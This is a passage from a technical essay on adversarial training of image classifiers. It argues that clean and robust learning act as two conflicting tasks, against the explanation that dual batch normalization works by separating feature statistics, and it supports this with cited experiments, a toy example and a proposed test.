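| Dual BN, adversarial | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |

The network trained with the output-matching loss is the strongest evidence against the original explanation. It uses mixed statistics and one γ and β throughout, yet it does at least as well as dual BN on both clean and attacked images. The loss in TRADES, an established adversarial training method, has a similar term, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why TRADES works.

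The result may not carry over to ImageNet, however, where the dispute began and where output matching has not yet replaced dual BN. There, Xie and Yuille had tried a related method that encourages similar logits for a clean image and its adversarial version. With one set of BN layers, it raised accuracy against PGD-2000 only from 20.9% to 23.0%, while dual BN reached 38.3%. The form of the penalty, its weight, the network and the perturbation budget relative to the image size could all contribute to the difference between the two results.

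Another of Xie and Yuille's experiments fits the idea of two tasks better than it fits their own explanation. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its BN layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. But when they retrained the BN layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy against PGD-2000 was 0%. If clean and adversarial images differed only in their feature statistics, retraining the BN layers should have helped in both cases. The filters of an ordinary network seem to extract features that an attack can easily change and that rescaling can't make reliable.

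The clean and robust tasks can conflict even when there is no gap in the statistics. In an invented example, a network has two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and two equally common classes. Feature A indicates the right class 75% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Feature B is right 95% of the time on clean images, but an attack can flip it. B is therefore the better feature for the clean task, and A for the robust task. Flipping B in every image leaves its mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, so clean and adversarial images have identical BN statistics.

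Separate affine parameters solve the problem, because the adversarial branch can set γ to 0 for feature B. Separate final layers also work, because the adversarial branch's layer can set its weights on B to 0. An output-matching loss penalises any reliance on B, but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Separate statistics would not help, because the clean and adversarial statistics are the same.

The real networks follow this pattern at 16/255, though separate statistics help a little there too. They don't follow it at 8/255, where separate statistics raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to 42.96%. A conflict between tasks alone can't explain that increase, so mixed statistics, or some side effect of putting both kinds of image in one batch, must also contribute.

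The two hypotheses also overlap, because both require some difference between clean and adversarial images. If the two kinds of image had exactly the same joint distribution of features and labels, the two terms of the loss would be equal and there would be only one task. But the difference can lie entirely in how features relate to classes, as it does for feature B, and leave the pooled distribution unchanged. The two-task hypothesis can therefore explain failed training without a large gap in BN statistics, but it doesn't rule one out.

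Many researchers still accept the older explanation. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) attributes the trade-off to a "mixture distribution problem" and uses separate BN layers for clean images during training. At test time, it drops those layers and sends every image through the BN layers trained only on adversarial images. This design is sensible because nobody has to guess whether a test image is clean or adversarial. It also implies that clean images don't need their own statistics after training.

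A better test would be to train networks with one set of BN layers, with and without the output-matching loss, and compare the matched distance between clean and adversarial features in each. If the loss restores robustness but the distance stays the same, the gap wasn't preventing it. If the distance also shrinks, the order of events during training would help show whether the gap causes the collapse, since it should then widen before accuracy under a strong attack falls. The comparison needs several training runs, an untargeted attack, and AutoAttack for the final figures.
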